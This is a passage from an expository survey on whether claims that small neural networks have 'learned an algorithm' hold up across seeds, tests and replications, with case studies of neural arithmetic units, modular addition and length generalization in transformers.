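# Reproducibility of claimed learned algorithms in small-scale neural network experiments

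## What it means to say a network has learned an algorithm

Machine learning researchers often train small neural networks on tasks with exact rules, such as adding numbers, sorting a list or composing permutations, and then report that the network has learned a particular algorithm. Such a claim is reproducible to the extent that it holds up under further training, on other test inputs and when other researchers check it. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's internal numbers how it computes its answers. The small networks matter partly as a guide to large ones. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argue that if different networks arrive at similar solutions to similar tasks, lessons from small models should carry over to the models people use. If not, they think the field should focus on tools for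 examining large models directly.

### Networks, training runs and seeds

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a list of numbers as input, multiplies and adds them through one or more layers, and produces a score for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest score. Training starts with random weights. A program compares the network's outputs with the correct answers on a set of examples, called the training data, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this thousands of times. The researcher sets aside other examples as test data and uses them only to measure accuracy.

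In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. Their network had only one layer and 512 hidden units. The task has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and they trained on 30% of them and tested on the rest. Researchers use tasks this small because they can list every possible input and know the correct answer to each.

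A training run is one complete training of a network from a random start. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs of the same code with different seeds therefore differ in their initial weights, the order of their examples and their final weights.

Even with the same seed, two training runs may produce different networks. Computers round the results of additions, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) notes that this affects any calculation split into parallel parts. *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for the widely used programming library PyTorch, warns that results may differ between software releases and types of processor "even when using identical seeds". These differences are tiny, but training can magnify them. *Nondeterminism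 and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing one weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, with everything else kept equal, produced a substantially different network. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, altered as little as one weight in one of them, and trained both with identical data order and no hardware noise. The copies reliably diverged if the change was made early in training, but not if the same change was made later.

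Two networks with different weights can implement the same algorithm. For example, shuffling a network's hidden units along with their connections doesn't change what it computes. But sometimes networks trained on the same task learn different algorithms. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 distinct whole numbers, holding the data order fixed and varying only the initial weights. The trained networks sorted perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, which gathers information from elsewhere in the list, some networks kept their full accuracy and the others fell to roughly zero, with almost nothing in between. Only the networks that needed both layers went on to sort longer lists almost perfectly. The one-layer solution also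 fails on short lists of consecutive numbers, but random draws rarely produce such lists, so measured accuracy at the training length was still perfect.

### Behaviour and mechanism

Two kinds of evidence bear on what a network has learned. Behavioural evidence consists of right answers, above all on inputs that were absent from the training data. Mechanistic evidence concerns the inside of the network: it shows that the weights carry out particular steps. Addition modulo 5 is small enough to show why a researcher might need both. The rule is to add two numbers from 0 to 4 and, if the sum reaches 5, to subtract 5, so that 3 + 4 gives 2. These are all the answers there are:

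| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A lookup table can store these 25 answers and read off the right one, while an adder can compute the ordinary sum and subtract 5 where necessary. Both answer all 25 questions correctly, and because there are no other questions, no test of behaviour can tell them apart. They do differ in how much memory and computation they use. As *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (2024) explains, a table saves computation but takes more memory, whereas a circuit that works the answer out needs very little storage and extends to new inputs.

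Testing a network on held-out pairs can rule out a table that stores only the training answers. If training covers 15 of the 25 pairs in addition modulo 5, such a table has no answers for the other ten. Success on those ten is therefore evidence against plain memorization, but it doesn't show which procedure the network uses. The network could add the two numbers and subtract 5 when the sum is 5 or more, or it could do the equivalent of moving a hand around a five-hour clock. A faulty procedure can also do well on a poorly chosen test. Ordinary addition, with no subtraction, gives the right answer for the 15 pairs whose sum is below 5, so it would pass a test that used only those pairs.

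*Learning to Execute* (2014), an early study of networks that predict the output of computer programs, acknowledges that a network could score well without learning correct addition, by memorizing every sum of two-digit numbers and applying those sums piece by piece to longer numbers. Because the training and test examples came from the same distribution, the study could not determine how much its network relied on memory. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, could run a harder test because the Neural GPU, an architecture designed for learning procedures such as multi-digit arithmetic, accepts numbers of any length. Their trained networks added more than 99% of random long numbers correctly, including numbers much longer than any in training, but failed when a digit had to carry across many places. In random binary numbers, a carry of *k*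 places occurs with probability 2^−*k*, or about one in a million for 20 places, so random testing would hardly ever have revealed the fault. Price and colleagues hold a network to the stricter standard because a simple algorithm has a defined output for every conceivable input.

Mechanistic evidence comes from examining a network's internals. The adder stores the ordinary sum as an internal value, which is 7 for 3 + 4. Overwriting the 7 with a 6 should change the output from 2 to 1, even though the inputs are still 3 and 4. This experiment is a causal intervention, which means changing a network's internal values and checking whether its output changes as it would under the proposed algorithm. The same experiment can't be done on the lookup table, because it doesn't store the ordinary sum.

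Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build this idea into a definition of what it takes for a system to implement an algorithm. Call the network L and the algorithm H. One map, τ, translates the network's internal values into the algorithm's variables, and another, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The two must then satisfy

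τ(Run(L, *i*)) = Run(H, ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* that the maps cover. In words, a researcher who interferes with the network and translates the result must get the same thing as one who makes the corresponding change in the algorithm and runs that. The network has to match the algorithm in what would happen under interference as well as in what does happen without it.

Whether a network has learned an algorithm depends heavily on which translations of its computation into an algorithm count. A complete record of every multiplication the network performs correctly describes how it got its answer, but *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that such a record always exists and is usually too long to explain anything. Shorter accounts need not be unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025)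 trained networks on simple logical functions. The networks were small enough that the researchers could list every candidate explanation, and they found that several different algorithms could pass the causal tests for the same network.

An analysis can also introduce the correct answers that it appears to reveal in a network. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi, 2026) examined a filter that keeps only the patterns in a network that fit modular addition. The filter averages the network's outputs over all pairs with the same modular sum. If a modulo-5 table contains only 1 + 2 = 3 and is blank for the four other pairs with that answer, such as 4 + 4, the averaged scores for all five pairs favour only 3, so the filtered table gets all five right. Janati and colleagues showed that a pure memorizer becomes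 perfect under the filter whenever the training data contain at least one example of each answer, so high accuracy after filtering does not identify the algorithm.

A network that does not use a lookup table has not necessarily learned an algorithm either. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how several large language models do arithmetic and found what they call a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorization or a general procedure. Many neurons each respond to some rough feature, such as one of the numbers falling in a certain range, and their combined effect is usually the right answer.

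### Existence, frequency and universality

Even if good evidence shows that one network computes its answers by the proposed steps, the sentence "networks learn this algorithm" can mean three things.

An existence claim is the claim that at least one training run produced the algorithm. One successful run proves it, even if every other run fails. The result is useful because it shows that the architecture can implement the algorithm and that training can produce it.

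A frequency claim holds that a stated share of runs, under stated conditions, produces the algorithm. One success proves only that the share is above zero. If one run in twenty worked, a researcher who trained a single network would have a 5% chance of seeing it succeed, and a researcher who kept training new networks until one worked would almost certainly have a success to report. Such a low rate is plausible, since Price and colleagues found that only a fraction of otherwise identical Neural GPU runs passed 99% accuracy on long inputs. Estimating a success rate requires many runs and a criterion, fixed in advance, for when a trained network counts as having solved the task.

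The most ambitious claim is universality, that networks trained on the task learn the same algorithm across seeds and architectures. A single run can only suggest which algorithm to look for, and the strict form of the claim is false if any run solves the task another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found such counterexamples for modular addition, where small changes in settings led to different algorithms. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, where the same features and circuits (parts of a network that carry out particular computations) arise every time, from weak universality, where only the underlying principles recur.

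Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, describes the gap between claims about one network and claims about networks in general as one between a sample and a population. Describing one network thoroughly is a legitimate aim, but interpretability researchers mostly want general conclusions. A trained network, fixed by its architecture, initial weights and data, is one draw from a population. Studies seldom specify that population, and without it a reader cannot tell which other networks the finding is supposed to cover.

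### What a repetition can show

Replication means repeating a study to see whether its finding holds, using the original or new code, networks or analysis. What it can show depends on what changes. Rerunning the same code with the same seeds checks that the code produces the published numbers, but it would also reproduce a lucky result. Retraining under the same conditions with new seeds produces new networks, so it helps show how often the result occurs. A universality claim requires finding the same result with a different architecture or different training settings. McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*, make nearly the same distinctions, which they call technical, statistical and conceptual replicability.

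The vocabulary is otherwise inconsistent. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reviewed 101 papers and found "reproducible" used for eight separate concerns. They say a new team tests replicability when it rewrites the code and runs it on the original data. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a major conference's reproducibility programme, classes the same exercise as a test of robustness and reserves "replicable" for work on different data. It is therefore safer to classify a repetition by what it changed than by the term its authors used.

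### Few runs, narrow conditions, unreported failures

Claims about learned algorithms often rest on few runs, which can show that a network can learn the algorithm but not much else. This problem extends beyond interpretability. In a survey by McDermott and colleagues, only about 32% of general machine-learning papers described the variance around their results. The claims are also often based on one architecture, one set of training settings and one kind of test input. For example, random sums almost never contain a long carry, so they rarely test whether a network can handle one.

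Failed runs may also go unreported, which is harder for outsiders to detect. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025), a study of how much document search results vary with the seed, judges it likely, without measuring it, that some researchers try seeds until the results look good. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) follows the better practice of reporting every run. Its experimenters trained eight language models that differed only in initial weights and data order. Five converged and three clearly did not, so a reader who saw only the five would have thought the training recipe was reliable. The paper lists all eight, sorted by a quality measure that the experimenters fixed before they began analyzing the models' internals.

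## Deciding whether one trained network has solved the task

When a task has a fixed list of possible answers, as addition modulo 113 does, a trained network can count as successful if it gets every answer right. Networks that output real numbers are harder to judge. A network given 7 + 5 may output 12.0003, and computer rounding can cause tiny errors even if the network has learned addition perfectly. Researchers have therefore often reported an average error, which can't show whether the network learned an exact rule.

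### What an average error hides

The usual measure is the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the right answers on the test examples. Suppose a network has to square a number and sees only inputs between 1 and 2 in training. The straight line 3*x* − 2.17 has a mean squared error of about 0.006 on that range, so its answers are typically off by less than 0.1. A network that had learned this line could score as well there as one that squares numbers with slightly wrong weights, but at *x* = 6 the line gives 15.8 instead of 36.

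*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that networks generally extrapolate correctly, however far from the training data, when they can represent the rule exactly, and that otherwise they learn an approximation that is accurate only where there was training data.

Testing outside the training range exposes such substitutes, but it isn't always a fair test. *Spec2Weights* (2026) includes a theorem that if two rules agree on the whole training range, the trained network will get at least one of them wrong elsewhere. In one of its experiments, networks learned income tax from incomes up to $500,000. The top rate of 37% starts above that, so the training data contained no information about it, and on higher incomes the networks were wrong by $30,800 on average. Arithmetic suits this kind of test better because its rules are the same for large and small numbers.

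Averaging the error over training runs hides how many runs found the rule. If nine runs out of ten are exact and the tenth is off by 100, the mean error is 10. It is also 10 if every run is off by 10. Training usually finds the rule in the first case and never does in the second.

### The Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit

Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, introduced a network layer designed to make exact arithmetic easy to learn. The Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit, or NALU, consists of one sub-unit that adds and subtracts, another that multiplies and divides, and a gate that chooses between them. For a list of inputs **x**, it computes

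W = tanh(Ŵ) ⊙ σ(M̂)

**a** = W**x**

**m** = exp(W log(|**x**| + ε))

**g** = σ(G**x**)

**y** = **g** ⊙ **a** + (1 − **g**) ⊙ **m**

Training adjusts Ŵ, M̂ and G. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The entries of W therefore lie between −1 and 1, and the formula is meant to push them towards −1, 0 or 1. In the first sub-unit, **a**, a weight of 1 adds an input, −1 subtracts it and 0 ignores it. The second, **m**, applies the same weights to logarithms, so a weight of 1 multiplies by an input and −1 divides by it. The small constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

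For example, with inputs 6, 3 and 5 and weights 1, −1 and 0, the first sub-unit gives 6 − 3 = 3 and the second gives 6 ÷ 3 = 2. A gate value of 1 selects the 3, and 0 selects the 2. If training leaves the gate at 0.5, the output is 2.5, which is neither the difference nor the quotient.

The simplest experiment by Trask and colleagues became the field's common test. The network receives 100 numbers and must output the result of an operation such as *a* × *b*, where *a* and *b* are the sums of two fixed groups of those numbers. It learns the groups and the operation from examples alone. Trask and colleagues divided each network's mean squared error by that of an untrained network and multiplied by 100, so 100 meant no better than untrained and 0.0 meant "perfect accuracy". The NALU scored 0.0 on addition, subtraction, multiplication, squaring and square roots, inside and outside the training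 range. The best conventional network scored 0.7 on squaring inside the range and 47.0 outside it. Trask and colleagues concluded that the NALU could learn arithmetic that extrapolates, and acknowledged difficulty only with division.

A network could score 0.0 with a considerable error. In a version of the test that supplies the numbers over 1,000 time steps, the NALU's mean squared error on multiplication was 47, but the table shows 0.0 because the untrained network's error was about 337,000. The scaling could also reverse a trend. On division in the original version, the NALU's raw error rose from 0.06 inside the training range to 0.29 outside it, yet its score improved from 5.3 to 0.7. Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, explain that the untrained network's error grows on larger numbers, which makes every other error look smaller.

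Trask and colleagues averaged ten runs in an experiment on evaluating programs, but did not report the number of runs for the arithmetic table. The NIPS 2018 conference accepted the paper and published three reviews of it. The reviewers asked about notation, figures and further experiments, but not about the number of runs or whether any had failed.

### A pass mark for arithmetic

Two students at the Technical University of Denmark noticed that the NALU did not learn consistently. In *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, Madsen and Johansen (2019) responded by replacing the average error with a success criterion that each trained network either passes or fails.

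They kept the test with 100 inputs and specified it in full. Each of the two sums covers 25 neighbouring inputs, and the two groups partly overlap. Inputs lie between 1 and 2 in training and between 2 and 6 in the test. Each sum is therefore at most 50 in training and averages 100 in the test.

The pass mark is the error of an imaginary network that is almost perfect. It performs the operation flawlessly, but each weight it uses to form the sums is off by ε = 0.00001. Madsen and Johansen estimated this network's mean squared error from *N* = 1,000,000 simulated test examples:

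threshold = (1/*N*) Σ (Op(W₁^ε **x**ᵢ, W₂^ε **x**ᵢ) − *t*ᵢ)²

Here Op is the operation, W₁^ε and W₂^ε are the slightly wrong weights for the two sums, and *t*ᵢ is the right answer. A trained network passes if its own error on the test range is below the threshold. The small allowance prevents a network that has learned the rule from failing because of rounding errors.

The threshold for success is strict, and it has to be computed for each task because any single cut-off would be too lenient for addition or too strict for multiplication. In an example from Madsen and Johansen's 2020 paper, weights that should be 1 are 0.99999 and weights that should be 0 are 0.00001. The average test input is 4. The 25 inputs that belong in a sum then contribute 0.001 too little, and the other 75 contribute 0.003 that shouldn't be there, so a sum of 100 comes out as 100.002. Adding two such sums gives an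 error of 0.004, while multiplying them gives an error of about 0.4.

Madsen and Johansen ran 4,800 experiments, each with 5 million training steps and about six hours on one processor core. Their main comparison used 100 seeds for each combination of network and operation. These are the shares of runs that passed:

| Network | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
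| Full NALU | 14% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition sub-unit alone | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| Multiplication sub-unit, after an adding layer | – | – | 31% | 0% |
| Ordinary linear layers | 100% | 7% | – | – |

Even 100 runs leave some uncertainty. The 31% has a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 41%, and the zeros are compatible with a true rate of up to 4%.

The full NALU contains both sub-units, so its low success rates suggest a problem with the gate. In a follow-up experiment, Madsen and Johansen recorded which sub-unit the gate selected in each of 100 runs and found that the selection was mostly random, whatever the task. Once the gate has settled on the wrong sub-unit, the right one no longer receives a useful training signal.

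Madsen and Johansen wrote that their results were "not different from the original results" but showed the importance of discussing sensitivity to initialization (the random starting weights). This is fair if the original result was an existence claim. Trask and colleagues didn't describe their set-up in detail, so 100 failures under somewhat different conditions can't show that their network failed. The full NALU can also learn multiplication on an easier problem, since 26% of runs passed when Madsen and Johansen gave it only four inputs and the target (*x*₁ + *x*₂) × (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄). But a reader of the original table would have expected the unit to learn arithmetic reliably, and it didn't, with success rates of 14% and 0%.

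### Sparse weights as a further criterion

A network can pass without computing its answer in the intended way. Madsen and Johansen therefore also measured how far the weights were from −1, 0 and 1, using a sparsity error:

sparsity error = maxᵢ min(|Wᵢ|, |1 − |Wᵢ||)

This measure is the largest distance from any weight to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1. It is 0 if every weight equals one of those values, and 0.5 in the worst case. It was computed only for networks that had passed.

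The addition sub-unit passed in all 100 addition runs, but its average sparsity error was 0.23. Two layers of addition can be exact without whole-number weights. For example, the first layer can send half of an input through each of two hidden units, and the second layer can add the halves. Every answer is right even though the first-layer weights of 0.5 have the largest possible sparsity error. Splitting inputs this way doesn't work for multiplication, and the multiplication runs that passed had an average sparsity error of only 0.0006.

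Whether a high sparsity error matters depends on the claim. The network with halved inputs has learned to add, but the claim that it first computes *a* and *b* and then adds them would be false. A low sparsity error doesn't show that the network has solved the task, because a weight of 1 on an input that the network should ignore has a sparsity error of zero but makes the answer wrong.

### How the threshold, range and checkpoint affect the verdict

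The value of 0.00001 is a convention, and a larger one would pass more networks. Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2022) note in their review of the field, *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, that researchers could also change the error measure or the form of the nearly perfect network. They ask that the threshold suit the task and the range, be the same for all the networks in a comparison, and not depend on the network under test. They also suggest a second, much looser threshold for units whose training later pushes the weights towards whole numbers. This threshold would be applied before that push begins, to show whether each weight is at least closer to the right whole number than to the wrong one. A failure at this stage would mean that training had not found the solution, while a failure only at the end would suggest that the rounding caused it.

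The choice of range can matter more. Mistry and colleagues tested single units with only two inputs, training on nine different ranges with 25 seeds each. These are the full NALU's success rates on five of them:

| Training range | Test range | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 2 | 16% | 0% | 60% |
| 1 to 2 | 2 to 6 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 1.1 to 1.2 | 1.2 to 6 | 76% | 0% | 0% |
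| 10 to 20 | 20 to 40 | 20% | 84% | 84% |
| −2 to 2 | −6 to −2 and 2 to 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A researcher who tried only the range from 10 to 20 would conclude that the NALU is good at multiplication and poor at addition. Results for the range from 1 to 2 suggest the opposite. Because the training and test ranges change together, the table doesn't separate how hard the rule is to learn from how hard the test is. But some of the zeros follow from the NALU's design. Its multiplication sub-unit takes the logarithm of each input's absolute value, which discards the sign, so it can't give the right product for both 2 × 3 and −2 × 3. All these tests draw random numbers from a range, so they may still miss faults that only specially constructed inputs reveal.

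Whether a network passes also depends on which stage of its training the researcher judges. Madsen and Johansen measured each network every 1,000 steps, which gives 5,000 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, per run. They chose the checkpoint with the lowest error on a separate set of examples from the training range, between 1 and 2. That checkpoint isn't necessarily the one that extrapolates best, but choosing the one with the lowest test error would give each run 5,000 chances to pass, and a network that extrapolated correctly only briefly would count as a success. Madsen and Johansen did use the test data to measure learning speed, reporting the first checkpoint that met the criterion there. That is reasonable for describing how quickly successful runs learn, but it would be a lenient way to decide which runs succeeded.

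### Later arithmetic units

In *Neural Arithmetic Units*, Madsen and Johansen replaced the NALU with two separate units, one for addition and subtraction and one for multiplication. Both keep their weights within fixed limits, and after an initial period training adds a penalty for weights that aren't whole numbers. The Neural Multiplication Unit avoids logarithms and computes

*y* = Πᵢ (Wᵢ*x*ᵢ + 1 − Wᵢ)

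so that an input with weight 1 enters the product and an input with weight 0 becomes a harmless factor of 1. It passed the 100-input multiplication test in 98% of runs, compared with 31% for the older sub-unit. The new addition unit passed every run on addition, with a sparsity error of 0.00003. The low sparsity error is weaker evidence here than it would be for the NALU, because the penalty forces weights towards whole numbers. Nor was the success general: when the training range was 1.1 to 1.2, no multiplication unit in the study passed a single run. Neither new unit can divide.

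In the same study, Madsen and Johansen found a correct solution that they didn't want. A network had to read handwritten digits from images and multiply them, and the image-reading part could output any number for a digit. It could represent a 9 as 81, and the multiplication unit could then recover the 9 with a weight of 0.1, since 0.1 × 81 + 1 − 0.1 = 9. Madsen and Johansen added another penalty to prevent this. They also had to change the success threshold, because a network that sometimes misreads a digit can't come within 0.00001 of a perfect solution. They took the new threshold from a network with the same image reader and correct multiplication built in.

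Mistry and colleagues compared the papers that followed the NALU and found that supposedly equivalent tests were not comparable. One group trained for 5 million steps with 100 seeds, while another trained for 50,000 steps with 10 seeds. One tested division as *a*/*b* and another as 1/*a*. The developers of the iNALU, an improved NALU, reported vast gains over the original, but another group found minor ones. The benchmark with nine ranges was meant to settle such disputes by testing every unit the same way. Only two units passed every run on every range: the iNALU on addition, and Madsen and Johansen's addition unit on addition and subtraction. Both began to fail on some ranges when the researchers added irrelevant inputs. No unit could divide on all nine ranges.

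The iNALU has a perfect score on addition, but one benchmark run can contain several attempts because the unit restarts from new random weights if its error stops improving. Restarting is a sensible way to get a working network, though the resulting success rate doesn't measure how often a single random start leads to the rule.

Designers have continued to use the benchmark. *The Domain Mixed Unit* (2025), for example, introduces a new arithmetic layer and compares it with the units Mistry and colleagues tested.

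### Checking every input or proving the rule

For some tasks, researchers no longer need a numerical threshold. An operation on two 8-bit whole numbers has only 65,536 possible input pairs, and every output bit is right or wrong. *NCPU* (2026) trained a network to carry out several such operations and reported that its only run, of 600,000 steps, did not reach 100% correct bits. *Sketchpad* (2026) describes a small model, pretrained on images and text, that learned operations including division, square roots and greatest common divisors. Its developers certified the trained weights by enumerating cases instead of estimating accuracy from a sample.

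Other projects prove that the learned rule is correct. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) converts each trained network into a logical formula and proves that the formula is equivalent to the intended one, including for problems of any larger size. It contrasts this with an earlier system whose developers counted a seed as successful once its training error was low enough, which doesn't test extrapolation.

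A proof can settle whether one network has solved the task, but not how often training produces such a network. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) trained networks on arithmetic using examples with intermediate steps, and extracted procedures that can be proved exact. Its main comparison used selected networks, and its experiments with different training schedules used a single seed, so the paper does not claim that its method is more robust across seeds than earlier methods.

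## How results differ between training runs, and how many runs a claim needs

A claim about how often training produces an algorithm requires checking many networks, because networks that differ only in their seed can perform equally well on inputs like those in training but very differently on longer ones. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 40 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 100. In one experiment, they trained ten networks on the same examples in the same order and changed only the initial weights. All ten ended with almost no training error and added numbers of up to 40 digits perfectly. On 100-digit numbers, some were nearly perfect and others were far worse.

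The scoring may exaggerate such differences, because a 100-digit sum counts as wrong if a single digit is wrong. If errors in different digits are independent, a network that gets each digit right 99.9% of the time will get about 90% of the sums right, while one that gets each digit right 99% of the time will get about 37%. Apart from two runs with almost no correct sums, more than 90% of the errors that Zhou and colleagues examined were single wrong digits. Ten runs are too few to show whether networks differ by degrees in this way or fall into distinct groups.

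### Two clusters of outcomes

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers of many sizes on two tasks, with 250 networks per size for counting and 200 for addition. In the counting task, the network receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and has to write out every number from the first to the second. In the addition task, as in Zhou and colleagues' work, the digits come in reverse order, so that the network starts with the units, and markers show which digits line up. Zhao and colleagues trained the counting networks on lengths up to 30 and tested them at length 60. They trained the addition networks on lengths up to 35 and tested them at length 40.

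At many sizes, runs with the same architecture and training settings formed two clusters, one with high accuracy on the longer inputs and one with low accuracy. The smallest networks all failed on the longer inputs. For example, one-layer counting networks were almost perfect at the training length, but none could count much further, however wide the layer was.

All-or-nothing scoring can create a gap where the underlying differences are gradual, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous error measure:

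error(*f*, *X*) = (1/|*X*|) Σₓ maxᵢ *L*(*f*(*x*₀ … *x*ᵢ₋₁), *x*ᵢ)

Here *f* is the network, *X* is the set of test examples, and *L* is the loss on the symbol *x*ᵢ, which is high if the network gave the correct symbol a low probability. The measure takes the highest loss in each example and averages these losses over all the examples. A small improvement in the network always changes the measure by a small amount. On this measure, the adding networks still formed two clusters. The evidence from counting is weaker because the failed runs were more spread out. About 25% of the two-layer counting networks failed, and these appeared as a wide, low bump in the distribution.

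Two clusters of scores suggest two kinds of solution, but they don't identify the algorithms. Gatmiry and colleagues could tell their two sorting algorithms apart because removing a layer disabled only one of them. Zhao and colleagues came closer to identifying rules in an experiment where networks learned to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted either moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one. On the test sentences, a network following the first rule would score 0% and one following the second would score 100%. Of 80 six-layer networks, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, which suggests they followed neither rule consistently.

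### Why the mean can mislead

When scores form two clusters, the mean may not be close to any network's actual score. Suppose every failed run scores 0% and every successful one scores 90%. If 40 of 100 runs succeed under one condition, the mean is 36% and the mode, or most common score, is 0%. If 60 of 100 succeed under another, the mean is 54% and the mode is 90%. A researcher who trained one network under each condition could easily see a jump from 0% to 90%, although the success rate rose by only 20 percentage points.

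Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained on addition. As the networks got wider or deeper, the mode jumped at a certain size, while the mean and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, where highly successful runs suddenly appeared. Most three-layer runs still failed, so a researcher who trained one network of each size would probably have concluded that three layers were too few. The experiment supports the existence claim that three layers can be enough.

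In the counting task, the mean was misleading in another way. With depth fixed, mean accuracy over all runs fell and then rose as the networks became wider, but mean accuracy among successful runs rose throughout. The overall mean fell at first because wider networks succeeded less often, even though those that succeeded counted better.

"Successful" has a loose meaning here. Zhao and colleagues used cut-offs of 20% accuracy for addition and 50% for counting, which are useful for separating the clusters. An adding network that gets a quarter of its long sums right is in the upper cluster, but it would not meet Madsen and Johansen's pass mark. A stricter criterion could only lower the success rates or leave them unchanged.

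### Initial weights, data order and rounding

To separate the effects of the initial weights and the data order, which a single seed often sets together, a researcher has to vary one and hold everything else fixed. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* describes such an experiment on an image classifier, with 100 runs for each source of variation. These are the standard deviations of test accuracy, a measure of how far runs typically fall from their average:

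| What varied between runs | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 |
| Data order | 0.25 |
| Random changes to the training images | 0.23 |
| Rounding in the graphics processor's software | 0.22 |
| All four | 0.26 |

Any one of the four sources alone produced nearly the full spread. If they had added independent amounts of variation, the last figure would have been about 0.47. According to the paper, training magnifies even the smallest difference until two runs differ as much as runs with different seeds. Fixing the initial weights therefore does little to make the result repeatable if the data order or the rounding still varies.

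Researchers disagree about how general this is. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, cites two studies in which the initial weights mattered more than the data order and one in which they mattered less. Jordan reproduced the effect of changing a single weight by the smallest possible amount, but found that it depended on how long training lasted. Findings also appear to conflict on timing. Kwok and colleagues found that the effect of a small disturbance fades rapidly as training goes on, whereas the image experiment still produced nearly the full spread when the randomness began after 50 of the 500 passes through the data. This may be because Kwok and colleagues disturbed a network once, while the image experiment kept giving the runs different random choices until training ended.

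Both the initial weights and the data order affect length generalization. Zhou and colleagues trained 15 networks, combining three sets of initial weights with five data orders. Accuracy on long sums varied considerably between data orders even when the initial weights were the same. Some initial weights did well with every data order, and Zhou and colleagues compare them to a lucky lottery ticket. With only three sets to compare, this is weak evidence, though it justifies a larger experiment. Increasing the number of weights in the network from 25 million to 268 million didn't noticeably reduce the variation.

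Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, found similar instability in transformers trained to add numbers of up to 16 digits. They trained the networks at the same time on related tasks, such as adding without carrying, with numbers of up to 32 digits. This often helped the networks add numbers longer than 16 digits, but not for every seed. They used five sets of initial weights with the same dataset and attributed all the variation to the initial weights. However, rounding differences could have caused some of it if the rest of the computation wasn't exactly repeatable.

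Accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits also rose and fell during each run, while accuracy on shorter sums stayed high. Zhou and colleagues saw similar fluctuations. Two runs may therefore differ partly because training happened to stop when accuracy was high in one and low in the other. Measuring accuracy at several late checkpoints from each run would show how much of the difference comes from when training stopped.

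Rounding differences may be enough to change whether a training run meets a criterion for success. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public collection of trained networks, describes two runs on addition modulo 113 with the same settings, seed and division of the data. Networks trained on this task often represent each number as a point on several circles, and a circle's frequency is the number of times the points go round it as the numbers run from 0 to 112. One run ended with five frequencies and 99.84% accuracy on the 8,939 held-out pairs, or about 14 mistakes, and the other ended with four frequencies and 100% accuracy. Only the second run would meet a criterion that required every answer to be right. 575-lab attributes the difference to rounding on the graphics processor, magnified over 40,000 training steps. This is plausible, but two runs can't confirm it. Repeating them with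 fully repeatable arithmetic would show whether the difference disappears.

Researchers can often use arithmetic that gives the same result every time. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, retrained six small networks on a laptop's main processor and got exactly the same weights each time. In the image experiment, switching off the graphics software's variable rounding slowed training by about 15%.

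Results also vary with the choice of test questions. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times and split the 10,000 test images in half. The runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 percentage points, so most of the apparent difference between fully trained networks was luck with particular images. Jordan found that this no longer held when the test data differed systematically from the training data. Length generalization is such a test, so large differences between seeds on long inputs probably reflect real differences between networks.

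### Estimating a success rate

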